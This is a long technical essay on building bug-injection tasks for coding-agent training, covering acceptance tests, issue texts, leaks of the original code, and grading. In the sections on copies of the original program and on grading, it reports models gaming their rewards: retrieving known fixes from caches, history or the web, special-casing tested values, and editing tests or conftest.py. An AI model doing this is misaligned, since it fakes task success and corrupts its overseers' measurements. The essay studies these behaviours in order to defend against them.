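Baidu's Qianfan team, which built SWE-Hub, says it aims for failures far from the edit but describes no separate check for distance. In the example, the eleven-item test of pages() also fails, and it leads the solver straight to the bug. A stricter pipeline could use the call graph to reject any candidate that fails a test calling the edited function directly. The Qianfan team has published no yields or costs for the agent, so outsiders can't tell how often it succeeds.

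Whether distance makes a bug harder is less certain than it sounds. Hariharan and colleagues measured how closely the rest of a program depends on a function f by its *harmonic centrality*:

H(f) = Σ 1 / dist(g, f), summed over every other function g,

where dist(g, f) is the number of calls on the shortest path from g to f. A function that never reaches f adds nothing. If page_items() calls pages(), and a function that draws the page calls page_items(), then H(pages) = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. When they deleted a function's body and told the solver which function it was, an increase of one standard deviation in centrality cut the odds of success by about 20%. The same increase in the function's length cut them by about 55%. When the solver had to find a hidden bug for itself, neither measure predicted difficulty clearly.

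As Hariharan and colleagues put more bugs into functions within four calls of each other, o4-mini's success rate fell, reaching zero with four bugs. Finding the bugs was a large part of the problem, since models that located at least one of the corrupted functions went on to complete the repair 59% to 92% of the time. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones would score higher. The experiment suggests that combining related bugs is a better way to set the difficulty of hidden bugs than choosing a well-connected function.

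### The acceptance test

Whatever the method, a script decides whether a candidate becomes a task. A minimal version looks like this:

```python
def accept(b):
    if not applies(b) or edits_tests_or_build_files(b):
        return False
    results = run_tests(b, limit=120)      # None if it takes over 120 seconds
    if results is None:
        return False
    broken = [t for t in T if results.get(t) != "pass"]
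    return 0 < len(broken) < len(T)
```

The first condition requires a patch that applies and changes only the program's own code, because the easiest way to make a test fail is to edit the test. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must construct a demonstration of a bug, also instructs the injector not to change dependencies or public function signatures. The time limit restricts the compute used for validation and grading, but it also discards real bugs that cause infinite loops. Hariharan and colleagues allow 60 seconds for a whole test suite.

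The last line contains the central rule that a bug must break at least one passing test. The upper bound excludes edits such as a missing bracket, which would satisfy that rule by stopping the whole file from loading. Han and colleagues reject such candidates by requiring that the repository remain usable, a condition missing from the rule that Yang and colleagues describe. Comparing the broken tests with T enforces Han and colleagues' condition only crudely. The edit `(n - size - 1) // size` breaks all three tests in the example repository, though the program still runs, so it would be better to check directly that the package loads.

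The code counts a test as broken if it is missing from the results, which can happen when its file no longer loads. SWE-Hub defines one group as the tests that fail and the other as the tests that pass, so a missing test belongs to neither and the reward would never check it.

Some pipelines require more than one broken test. Hariharan and colleagues require five, to guard against tests that miss subtle errors. Yang's requested bugs, rewritten functions and undone pull requests each break a median of 3 or 4 tests, so the same threshold would remove at least half of each type. Wei and colleagues set a minimum number of changed files and failing tests, then undo the bug one file at a time. If undoing the changes to a file makes no failing test pass, they reject the candidate. This check catches changes that don't contribute to the failures, but it can also reject two real bugs that break the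 same tests, as it would with the pair in the combined example if the k test were the only one.

Now take a candidate for pages() in which the model has replaced part of the formula with a number:

```python
def pages(n, size):
    return (n + 4) // size
```

The two tests of pages() and the one test of page_items() all use a page size of 5. At that size the new line gives the same result as the original, so the tests pass and the script rejects the candidate, just as it rejects the harmless `size + n - 1`. But the function is now wrong for nearly every other page size. It returns 2 pages for three items at three to a page and 0 for five items at ten to a page, when both need 1.

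Of the 31,950 bugs that Yang and colleagues requested, 14,063 broke no test. Some were harmless and some were probably real bugs that the tests missed, but the test results don't show which are which. The surviving tasks therefore lean toward code with good tests and faults that those tests can detect. The Qianfan team notes that the subtlest bugs may be the hardest to certify, and suggests writing a new test whenever a plausible bug breaks none of the existing ones. *CyberForge* (2026), a system that plants security flaws in C and C++ projects, instead requires the altered program to pass every existing test, and a separate input to trigger the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. This suits security flaws, which often escape a project's tests, but every task needs a working trigger.

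### Which method to use

Rule-based edits are the sensible way to start with a new language or a small budget, because they need only a parser and a set of rules. SWE-Hub uses tree-sitter, a parser that handles many languages, and keeps each language's rules in a configuration file, so adding a language means writing a new file. Most of the edits are small and mechanical, and a pipeline can drop the rules that break little or only cause crashes.

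Asking a model for bugs is the quickest way to reach every tested part of a program. Yang and colleagues generated the 402 candidates behind their 267 Flask bugs in 23 minutes for $2.47, and tested them in 14 minutes. Those bugs broke 89% of the tests in the suite, whereas SWE-bench's 11 Flask tasks break 15 of 207 tests, or 7%. Yang and colleagues say a project's history contains few bugs for most of its tests to catch, because developers write most tests alongside code that already works and careful maintainers don't merge changes that break them. The generated bugs broke about 1.6 different tests per task and SWE-bench's broke 1.4, so most of the difference in coverage comes from having 24 times as many tasks.

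Undone pull requests are worth their higher price when the aim is to reproduce changes that developers made. These tasks typically touch two functions, and the middle half of them edit between 8 and 55 lines. Their supply is limited, since Yang and colleagues got only 2,344 from 108 repositories, or about 22 each, compared with about 166 requested bugs per repository. They also cluster in the parts of a project that its maintainers have been changing. Rewriting functions costs less, gives edits of a similar size, and works on code with no useful history, provided the docstrings are good. Combining bugs makes sense once there is a pool of valid bugs and the solver finds single ones too easy.

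Price and yield do not show which bugs are most useful for training a model. Requested bugs, the most plentiful kind, did worst in Yang's training comparison. Agents can also cause bugs by accident while adding features, as in BugPilot, a method not on this list.

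## Describing the bug without giving away the original code

Besides a broken program and a list of failing tests, a task needs an instruction for the solver. This can be an issue that a model writes in the style of a user's complaint, or a request to make some of the failing tests pass, with those tests included.

The bug in pages() shortened its last line to `n // size`. The failing test, `pages(11, 5) = 3`, gives the solver the function, an input and the right answer, and the solver can rerun it to check whether it has finished. The test already exists, so nobody has to write it, and it is precise. But it covers a single case, which the wrong formula `n // size + 1` also passes. An issue text can instead give the general rule, that a partly full last page still counts as a page, without revealing which function is at fault or which inputs the grader will try. The solver then has to find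 the fault and write its own check, as a programmer with a bug report would.

A script can't easily tell a good bug report from a bad one, so Wei and colleagues give their solver test changes instead of writing issue texts.

### How SWE-smith writes an issue text

Yang and colleagues give a model the diff that introduced the bug, the source code of one randomly chosen fail-to-pass test, and the output of the tests on the broken program. They also include a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as an example of style. The model has to write an issue in that style and, where possible, include code that reproduces the problem by raising an error or by printing the wrong output alongside the expected one. They tell the model not to explain the cause or the fix, or mention which test failed. They also tell it to copy the example's faults, such as rambling or bad formatting.

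Writing an issue text costs more than three times as much as producing a valid requested bug. Yang and colleagues could not rely on real issues alone, because only 708 of their tasks, all made by undoing pull requests, had one.

The model that writes the text is given the answer, and only the prompt keeps it from revealing that answer. Yang and colleagues did not check the texts for leaks or missing information. The model is also given the source of just one failing test, so when two bugs are combined, its text may describe only one of them.

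An incomplete bug description does little harm in SWE-smith, because the solver can run and read the failing tests. That access also means that keeping the original code out of the description hides rather little. Yang and colleagues suggest deleting the fail-to-pass tests before using the tasks for evaluation. The description then has to cover everything the deleted tests check.

### How much the wording matters

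Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of text on the same 600 undone pull requests: fixed templates, the source and output of one fail-to-pass test, the model-written text, and the original GitHub issue. The templates ranged from no information to the type of failure, the file, the function and a failing test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks with each kind of text. For each kind, the researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 259 successful runs, and they tested all four students on SWE-bench Verified.

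| Text given to the solver | Successful runs by Claude | Tasks the student solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |
| Failing test and its output | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Written by a model | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Original issue | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |

The best and worst students are 1.4 points apart, or about 7 tasks out of 500, which is less than the error on any of the four scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that model-written text is about as good as real issues. The scores are consistent with that, but also with no difference among the four. Differences would be hard to detect anyway when students solve fewer than 8% of the tasks. The model-written texts may also have had a small advantage because they imitated issues from the benchmark used for testing.

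The students' behaviour differed much more clearly than their scores. The student trained on model-written text tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 test runs, compared with 127 for the one trained on failing tests. Claude had no reason to write a reproduction script when it already had a failing test, so the second student's training data contained few examples of reproducing a bug. Yang and colleagues attribute that student's lower score to this, but a 0.4-point gap is too small to show it. The habit probably matters more outside the experiment, since real bug reports seldom come with a failing test.

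Claude succeeded least often when templates described the bug, and its runs contained 31% fewer distinct actions than its runs with model-written text. Failing tests led to the most successes, 19% more than model-written text. The comparison of student models doesn't reflect this advantage because they all trained on the same number of runs. A team that pays for each attempt would get more training data from failing tests, and might sensibly mix them with model-written text.

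### Separating the symptom from the cause

When a bug sits close to the test that catches it, a description of the failure tends to include details of the code that point to the cause. *SWE-Hub* therefore uses a separate Issue Agent to write the description after the tests have confirmed the bug. The text must contain the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem and a little evidence, such as a log. It must not name the changed function or file as the cause, suggest a fix, or explain the fault in terms of the code. A filter rejects texts that break these rules. The agent varies its style between a short user complaint, a maintainer's numbered steps and a report that is mostly error output. Where it can, it writes a small self-contained example of the failure and runs it to confirm that it works. *SWE-Hub* gives no figures on how many texts the filter rejects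 or how many leaks it misses.

For the `n // size` bug, an issue text that breaks the rules might read:

> `pages()` no longer adds `size - 1` before dividing, so it rounds down. Please put that back.

The solver only has to type what it has read. A text can fail in the opposite direction as well:

> Paging is broken in the latest version. Some of my data doesn't show up.

This could describe a dozen faults, and a solver without the tests would have to guess which one to look for. A better text stays with what a user would notice:

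> I have 11 letters, a to k, and show 5 per page. Page 3 should contain k, but `page_items(list("abcdefghijk"), 3, 5)` returns an empty list. Pages 1 and 2 are fine.

The user calls page_items(), which calls the faulty function, pages(). The solver can reproduce the failure immediately but still has to trace it to pages(). If no other function depended on pages(), any reproduction code would have to call it by name.

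Some texts describe the symptom accurately and still leave the solver unable to know what the original did. Suppose the injected bug deletes the whole check at the top of page_items(), and a hidden test requires an empty list for page −1. Without the check, Python counts backward from the end of the list and returns the letters b to f. An issue text might read:

> `page_items()` gives me b to f when I ask for page −1, which doesn't exist.

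A solver could fix the bug by returning an empty list or raising an error, and many programmers would prefer the error. The original program returned an empty list, so a solver that raises an error loses the reward for a reasonable repair, which is a false fail. Adding "I expected an empty list" to the bug description solves the problem, as would documentation that describes the behaviour or other code that depends on it.

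Every result that the fail-to-pass tests require should follow from the issue text, the documentation or the remaining code. The model that wrote the issue text is a poor judge of this because it has seen the diff. A second model could check it better by trying to predict the required results from the issue text and the broken repository, without seeing the diff or the tests. If it can't, the issue text needs more detail.

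### Copies of the original program

Even a perfect issue text doesn't stop a solver from finding the original code, which is usually public. A solver that copies it back will pass every test. The repair is correct, so this isn't a false pass and no stronger test would catch it. But training then rewards searching for a copy over working out the fault.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes similar tasks, which Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, used as part of the training for its Composer 2.5 model. An agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to write it again, with the tests as the reward. As the model improved, it began to find ways to avoid writing the code itself. In one case it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a cache that an earlier tool had left behind. In another it reconstructed an outside library's interface from compiled files. Cursor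 found both cases through automated monitoring of the runs.

The best measurements of models looking up the answer come from benchmarks of mined tasks, where the answer is the developer's later fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, also from Cursor, Jain had a model read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. Opus 4.8 searched the public web in 57% of runs and the project's history in 9%. When Jain removed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point.

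Opus 4.8's score dropped by 14 points. It would have dropped by about 55 if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. The smaller number is more relevant for a benchmark, but the larger one matters for training because each of those runs would have earned a reward for looking up the answer, whether or not the model needed to.

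The copies are in predictable places, and each has a general defence:

| Where the original survives | Defence |
|---|---|
| Version history | Delete it after injecting the bug and save the broken code as a single new commit |
| An installed copy of the package | Make the environment load the solver's copy of the code and delete all others |
| Caches and compiled files | Delete them, then rebuild from the broken code |
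| Documentation | Keep the descriptions and remove generated pages that reprint the source |
| Public package index and code-hosting sites | Install dependencies in advance and turn the network off |
| Anywhere else | Search every file for the text that the bug removed |

Defences designed for mined tasks don't always work for injected bugs. The answer to a mined task is in the project's later history. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents on benchmark tasks, removes that history but keeps everything up to the starting commit, so that agents can consult it as working programmers do. With an injected bug, the earlier history contains the original program. Wei and colleagues delete all of it and start again from one commit, citing a 2025 discussion on SWE-bench's issue tracker about loopholes in the state of its repositories. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its own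 images. Jain's stricter setup also begins with a single commit, but restores the old history for grading so that the tests run as usual. The drawback of starting from a single commit is that the solver never practises using a project's history.

An agent with network access may also find the original code online. Jain's setup blocks everything except a list of package registries, which the agent may need for installing dependencies. But if the bug was injected into a published package, the registry holds the original too. Nearly every original in SWE-smith is a published Python package, so the agent could download it. If only the local routes to the original are closed, the agent may look for it online instead. Poolside, which builds coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after it cleaned up the local project, its agents looked for the project and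 its reference solution on GitHub.

Installed copies of the original code are easy to overlook because they cause no error. If installation copied the package into Python's library folder, the original stays there after the injector changes the repository. The tests may import that copy, and then the bug appears to have no effect. Other software can also contain copies, since some packages, including Python's own installer, bundle small libraries they depend on.

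The pipeline itself creates some of the caches. When the tests run on the original program, Python saves compiled versions of the program's files, and pytest, a common test runner, keeps a list of the tests that failed last time. A container that has been through both validation runs can therefore hold the original code and the names of the fail-to-pass tests. The simplest remedy is to build the solver's container from the clean image, apply the bug, and never reuse a container from validation. SWE-Hub gives each candidate a fresh container, but to save start-up time it also takes containers from a pool and cleans them between uses, so it depends on thorough cleaning.

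The final search takes little effort. For pages(), a script would look for `(n + size - 1) // size` in every file in the container and report any match. It would have to unpack archives first, and it would miss compiled code, where only names and pieces of text stay readable. Searching for the names of deleted functions helps find compiled copies. Short, common lines such as `return []` will match in many files, so the script should look for the longest distinctive passage that the bug removed.

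Clean-up cannot remove code that the solver has memorized. Models train on large amounts of public code and may be able to reproduce part of a popular library from memory. In November 2025 the maintainers of SWE-bench (2025) announced that they would compare submitted repairs with the reference fixes and question any submission in which more than 20% matched exactly. That threshold would be of little use for injected bugs, because many of them change only a few lines and have one obvious repair. Anyone who understands pages() might write the original line. An exact match is more suspicious when it runs to dozens of lines or restores the wording of a deleted comment. Jain prefers to avoid the problem by testing on private repositories, and a training pipeline with access to private code could do the same. Otherwise, the most useful evidence is the record of the run, which shows whether the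 solver traced the fault or went straight to the right line without reading anything that could have led it there.

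## Grading a repair, and how wrong repairs pass

When the solver stops, a script decides whether to reward it. The script looks much like the one that accepted the bug, and it uses the same list T of tests that passed on the original program:

```python
def grade(r):
    box = fresh_container(image)          # the original program
    box.apply(b)                          # now the broken program
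    if not box.apply(r):
        return 0
    box.restore(test_files)               # the original tests
    results = box.run_tests(limit=120)    # None if it takes over 120 seconds
    if results is None:
        return 0
    return int(all(results.get(t) == "pass" for t in T))
```

The repair r is a patch, the difference between the broken program and the solver's final files. Applying it in a fresh container discards everything else the solver did, such as installing a package or altering a library that the tests import. The repair might work only with such a change in place.

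A patch that does not apply earns nothing, a condition that *SWE-growth* also writes into its reward formula.

The grading script restores the original test files after the repair, because the solver may have changed them. Otherwise, a solver could pass by changing the expected 3 to a 2 in the test for pages(). The script should also restore the test runner's settings. With pytest, it should delete any new conftest.py files, since these run before the tests and can skip them or replace the functions they call. Other tests that the solver wrote can stay, because the script counts only the tests in T.

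The last line checks the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests together and treats a missing result as a failure. Running only the tests closest to the bug would be faster, but it can let wrong repairs pass. For example, a solver could respond to the earlier `>=` bug in page_items(), which leaves the last page empty, by making pages() return one page too many. The test that expects k would pass again, and a grader that ran only that test's file would accept the repair, even though both tests of pages(), which are in another file, would fail.

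SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collected the 877 patches from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and ran every test file in the repository on each one. They ignored tests of coding style and reran the deciding tests 20 times on the developer's patch to exclude flaky ones. Sixty-eight patches, 7.8% on average, failed a test that the developer's patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One patch changed how Django writes session data in an old format and failed an existing test of the function that reads that format. A bug-injection pipeline has already run the whole suite within a time limit to accept the bug, so there is little reason to grade repairs with fewer tests.

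### A wrong repair that earns the reward

Return to the bug that shortened the last line of pages() to `n // size`, and suppose the solver submits this:

```python
def pages(n, size):
    return n // size + n % size
```

In Python, `%` gives the remainder after division. For ten items at five to a page the function returns 2 + 0 = 2, and for eleven it returns 2 + 1 = 3. Both tests of pages() pass, as does the test that expects k, so the solver gets its reward. But the function returns 4 pages instead of 3 for twelve items, and 6 instead of 3 for fourteen. The formula adds the number of leftover items instead of adding one page to hold them, so it is right only when the last page is full or holds a single item. At this page size it is right for two list lengths in five, and at twenty items to a page for one in ten. With two items to a page it is always right, so another test at that size would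 not expose the error.

If an injector had offered the same line as a bug, the acceptance script would have rejected it for breaking no test. The grading script runs the same tests, so it would accept as a repair any wrong version of a function that the acceptance script rejects for this reason. The candidate `(n + 4) // size`, rejected earlier, would also earn the reward, as would any bug that Yang and colleagues requested in a tested function and then discarded for breaking no test.

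Accepting a bug therefore shows only that the tests detect that bug on at least one input, here a list of eleven items. It doesn't show whether they would catch an error on a list of twelve items, or a mistake that a solver might make but the injector didn't.

### How a repair can pass without restoring the program

A false pass is a repair that earns the reward although it does not restore the intended behaviour. The crudest kind writes the tested case into the code:

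```python
def pages(n, size):
    if n == 11 and size == 5:
        return 3
    return n // size
```

The solver has to know the tested values to do this, as it does in SWE-smith.

Other wrong repairs are more innocent and restore only part of the behaviour. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task in which a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. It passed the developer's test, which used data with gaps in both x and y, but failed whenever only one of them had a gap. Wang and colleagues found a similar case in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A setting that should have accepted fractions between 0 and 1 caused an error, and the repair fixed this for only some fractions.

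A repair can also remove an error without fixing its cause. SymPy, an algebra library, wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. An agent called CodeStory made SymPy skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false errors, but it also let users create points that the library is supposed to forbid. The developer had instead corrected the check.

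The last kind removes behaviour that no test covers. Take the `>=` bug in page_items() again. A solver could delete the whole check:

```python
def page_items(items, page, size):
    start = (page - 1) * size
    return items[start:start + size]
```

The test that expects k passes, and a page number that is too high still gives an empty list, as slicing past the end of a list does in Python. But page −1 returns the letters b to f, as it did when an injected bug deleted the same check. This time the repair removed the lower limit, which the bug had not touched.

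Wang and colleagues examined 22 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Eleven had damaged something that worked before, and six were partial fixes. Three more contained changes unrelated to the issue, one of which added duplicate entries to a list in Django. The remaining two had plain errors, such as catching an exception type the file never defines. None of the patches special-cased a test, presumably because the agents could not see the tests. In 8 of the 22, the fault lay in a change that the developer's patch did not make. This suggests a simple warning sign for injected bugs. The functions the bug touched are known exactly, so the pipeline can flag a repair that alters others.

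### How often it happens

Researchers found wrong repairs that passed tests well before language models could repair code. The repair programs of the 2010s typically searched for any edit that made a failing test pass. According to Wang and colleagues' review of that work, Martinez and others (2015) inspected 84 passing patches for Java bugs by hand and judged only 11 correct. Qi and others (2015) found that most of the passing patches they studied only deleted the functionality in question. Smith and others (2015) showed that a second set of tests, withheld from the repair program, could help expose such patches. Researchers came to call these patches *overfitting*.

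Wang and colleagues warn that these findings may not apply to SWE-bench, where agents work from the text of an issue without seeing the tests. By the same reasoning, they probably do apply to injected bugs whose tests the solver can read. But the old programs understood little of the code they edited, so 11 in 84 is surely too pessimistic for a current model.

The best recent estimate comes from Wang and colleagues' study. Their program, PatchDiff, prompts a small language model for a test that passes with the agent's patch and fails with the developer's, or the reverse. It keeps a test only if the test passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

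A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue text didn't specify what the program should do. One undecided patch let users save a matplotlib figure to disk but discarded the canvas it was drawn on, and nobody had specified whether to keep the canvas. Including the patches that had failed the full test suite, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. For an injected bug, graders could settle such cases by comparing the patch with the original program, though the result would not always be sensible.

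Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passing, across its Lite and Verified subsets. Their program used GPT-4o to write extra tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the developers'. Two of the researchers then reviewed any differences. The program identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task examined. On those 36 tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong, but the percentages would be much lower over the whole benchmark.

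Some of the 345 passed because of a fault in the grader. SWE-bench reads test results from the printed log, and some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next. The parser recorded the description as the name, so one task listed "Regression for #9362" among its required tests. Yu and colleagues found such errors in the test lists of more than half the tasks in both subsets. A corrected parser exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the extra tests also caught.

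A repair can pass its tests and still be one that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, along with 47 patches by the projects' developers that had already been merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the developers' patches, so METR expressed every score as a share of 68%. After this adjustment, the automatic grader still scored the models 24 points higher on average than the maintainers did, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

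The false-pass rate is not one half, because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality. Their other two main reasons, damage to other code and failure to do what the issue asked, are wrong behaviour. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would have revised the patch after the first review, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. Still, a reward that depends only on tests gives a solver no reason to write code that a maintainer would accept.

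All of these rates come from mined tasks. Equivalent figures for injected bugs are hard to find, but published solve rates give an upper limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 17.0% of its attempts at the hardest third of a sample of SWE-smith tasks. Assuming that the tests rejected few correct repairs, at most about 17% of its wrong repairs on these tasks passed, and the rate would be that high only if every pass was false.

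Results in *SWE-growth* also suggest that fewer than 10% of its solver's wrong repairs passed. The solver, a 30-billion-parameter model, made four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs and failed all four on 47 of them. If each wrong repair had an independent 10% chance of passing, the expected number of bugs with four failures would be at most about 41, even if the solver never found a correct repair. However, 63 bugs is a small sample, and false passes are likely to cluster on a few poorly tested functions.

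Wrong repairs could pass more often for injected bugs than for mined ones, because nobody wrote the tests with the injected bugs in mind, or less often, because most injected bugs have a short and obvious repair.

### Correct repairs that fail

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how often the opposite error occurs in mined tasks. For OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, and in a further 18.8% they checked features that the description left out.

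OpenAI gives an example of each. The tests for one task from pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that uses a different function name fails before any test runs. A SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three problems. The task description covers only the last, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It represents 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the rest. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed. METR had its maintainers review some patches the grader had rejected, and they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about a fifth, so METR's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

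OpenAI had recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Teams of five engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. The agents judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers 249, and OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Most of the faults were again false fails, caused by overly strict tests or by descriptions that omitted a requirement. The agents found tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

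The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the unstated requirements, or known the developer's fix. Jain's analysis of Opus 4.8 makes the last explanation plausible. Small score differences between models at this level are therefore weak evidence of a difference in repair skill.

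The audits do less damage to the scores that matter most here, because a model trained on injected bugs is usually compared with the same model before training, on the same tasks and with the same faulty tests. *SWE-growth* reports a rise from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, far below the level at which the broken tasks would limit further gains. If none of this 4-point gain came from broken tasks, it would equal a gain of 5.7 points on the sound ones. The audits do undermine using such a score to estimate how many real issues the model could fix.

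Injected bugs avoid some of these false fails because the code that the tests import usually still exists in the broken program. The solver seldom has to guess a name unless the bug deleted the function. A problem like the SymPy one still occurs when a task combines several bugs but its issue text describes only one. Letting the solver read the failing tests fixes this, but it also lets the solver special-case them. Pipeline designers have to choose between false fails and special-cased repairs, or hide the tests and put more work into the issue text.

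### What wrong rewards do to training

A 10% false-pass rate means that one in ten wrong repairs earns the reward. For training, the important number is the share of rewarded repairs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the solver is right.

Suppose a solver makes 100 attempts and 30 are right. Seven of the 70 wrong ones pass, so 37 attempts earn the reward and 7 of them, or 19%, are wrong. If only 5 attempts are right, then 9.5 of the 95 wrong ones pass on average, and 9.5 of 14.5 rewarded attempts, or 66%, are wrong. In general, if c is the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that pass,

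wrong share of rewards = f(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c)).

False fails raise this share by removing correct repairs from the denominator. If the tests also reject a fifth of the correct repairs, the 19% becomes 23%.

The value of 10% is close to the rate implied by Wang and colleagues' study of three agents. The agents passed about 58% of tasks, and an estimated 11% of those passes were wrong, which implies that roughly 13% of their wrong repairs passed.

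In practice, a pipeline knows how many attempts passed but not how many were right. The formula can be turned round to start from the pass rate. Yang and colleagues sorted SWE-smith tasks by difficulty, using a model trained on human ratings, and had Claude attempt 1,000 tasks of each kind:

| Tasks | Attempts that passed | Wrong share if f is 5% | Wrong share if f is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.6% | 4% | 8% |
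| Medium | 41.0% | 8% | 16% |
| Hard | 17.0% | 26% | 54% |

The last two columns are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the tests for hard tasks are as good as those for easy ones. Even under that assumption, rewards are least reliable for hard tasks, which are the tasks most worth training on.

When a model is fine-tuned on attempts that passed the tests, it learns to imitate any wrong repairs among them. Yang and colleagues kept 6,457 passing runs out of 17,906. If 10% of the wrong runs passed, about a fifth of those 6,457 end in a wrong repair. The researchers then kept at most three runs per task, because they had noticed that many runs of the same easy task made the trained model worse. This limit probably raised the share of wrong repairs a little, since it removed runs from the tasks that Claude solved repeatedly, where a pass is most likely to be a correct repair.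 The harm may still be modest. A run that ends in a wrong formula can contain a good search for the faulty function and a good script for reproducing the bug, and the model learns from those as well. The share of wrong examples also stays fixed once the data is assembled.

Reinforcement learning lacks that safeguard because it makes whatever earned the reward more frequent. If special-casing a test works on one task, it will work on many others, and the solver will do it more often as training continues. The false-pass rate therefore rises, so a measurement from the start of training underestimates the later rate.

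The way many systems calculate the update makes false passes more harmful. *SWE-growth* trains on groups of four attempts at the same task and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When two of the four attempts pass, each of those two gets an advantage of +1. When only one passes, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A lone success on a task the solver otherwise fails is therefore reinforced most strongly, and it is also the most likely to be a false pass. If all four repairs are wrong and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 34% chance that at least one does. Correct grading would produce no update from such a group, but a false pass trains the solver toward a wrong repair.

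One protection against wrong repairs is to require more than one success. Before it uses a stronger model's repairs as examples, *SWE-growth* requires that model to pass at least two of its four attempts. The rule is meant to find reliable teachers, but it would also cut the 34% to about 5% if wrong repairs were independent. They seldom are, because a model that misreads a function once tends to misread it the same way again, and two identical wrong repairs pass or fail together. Better tests help more, including tests that record the original program's outputs.

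### Comparing the repair with the original text

Since the pipeline records exactly what the bug changed, it could skip the tests and reward a repair for resembling the original code. The early repair models of Allamanis, Ye and their colleagues learned from exact matches with the original. A less strict version rewards a repair in proportion to how much its text overlaps with the original. Grading this way takes very little compute or setup, because it doesn't require installing the project or running any code, and it avoids flaky tests.

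It also has errors of its own. Here are four repairs of pages():

| Last line of the repair | Correct? | Tests | Similarity to the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(n + size - 1) // size` | Yes | Pass | Identical |
| `-(-n // size)` | Yes | Pass | Low |
| `n // size + n % size` | No | Pass | Low |
| `(n + size + 1) // size` | No | Fail | 21 of 22 characters |

The similarity score does not give a good reward to a correct repair that uses a different approach, but it gives almost the full reward to a line with the wrong sign, which the tests reject. It scores the two repairs in the middle alike, though only one is correct. It also favours a solver that has found a surviving copy of the original code or memorized it.

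Models can learn from rewards of this kind, though Yang and colleagues call them superficial. In their comparison, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, trained with such a reward on 11 million examples, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while their own model, trained on 5,016 runs that had passed the tests, solved 40.2%. The two models differ in size and in the software that guided them through each task, so the comparison can't settle which reward is better. But the first reward made training on 11 million examples possible because it doesn't need a working environment for each task, and building that many environments would be far beyond any current pipeline.

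A similarity score would also give partial credit when bugs are combined, rewarding a solver that repairs one of two faults even if no test result changes. In the diagnostic run of *SWE-growth*, all four attempts got the same reward in 50 of 63 groups, so the rewards in those groups gave no basis for comparing attempts. A similarity score would separate most of those attempts, though partly by irrelevant differences such as variable names.

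The two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses. A repair that passes the tests and matches the original text, apart from comments and spacing, cannot be a false pass, so the pipeline can reward it without further checks. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 133 passing patches matched the developer's in this way. The share should be higher for injected bugs, because so many of them change only a line or two. Any false passes must be among the repairs that pass the tests but differ from the original, so extra tests or a human reader will help most there. A low similarity score should send a repair to that second check, but the solver should not lose its reward because of the score alone. Withholding the reward would penalize correct solutions that differ from the original.

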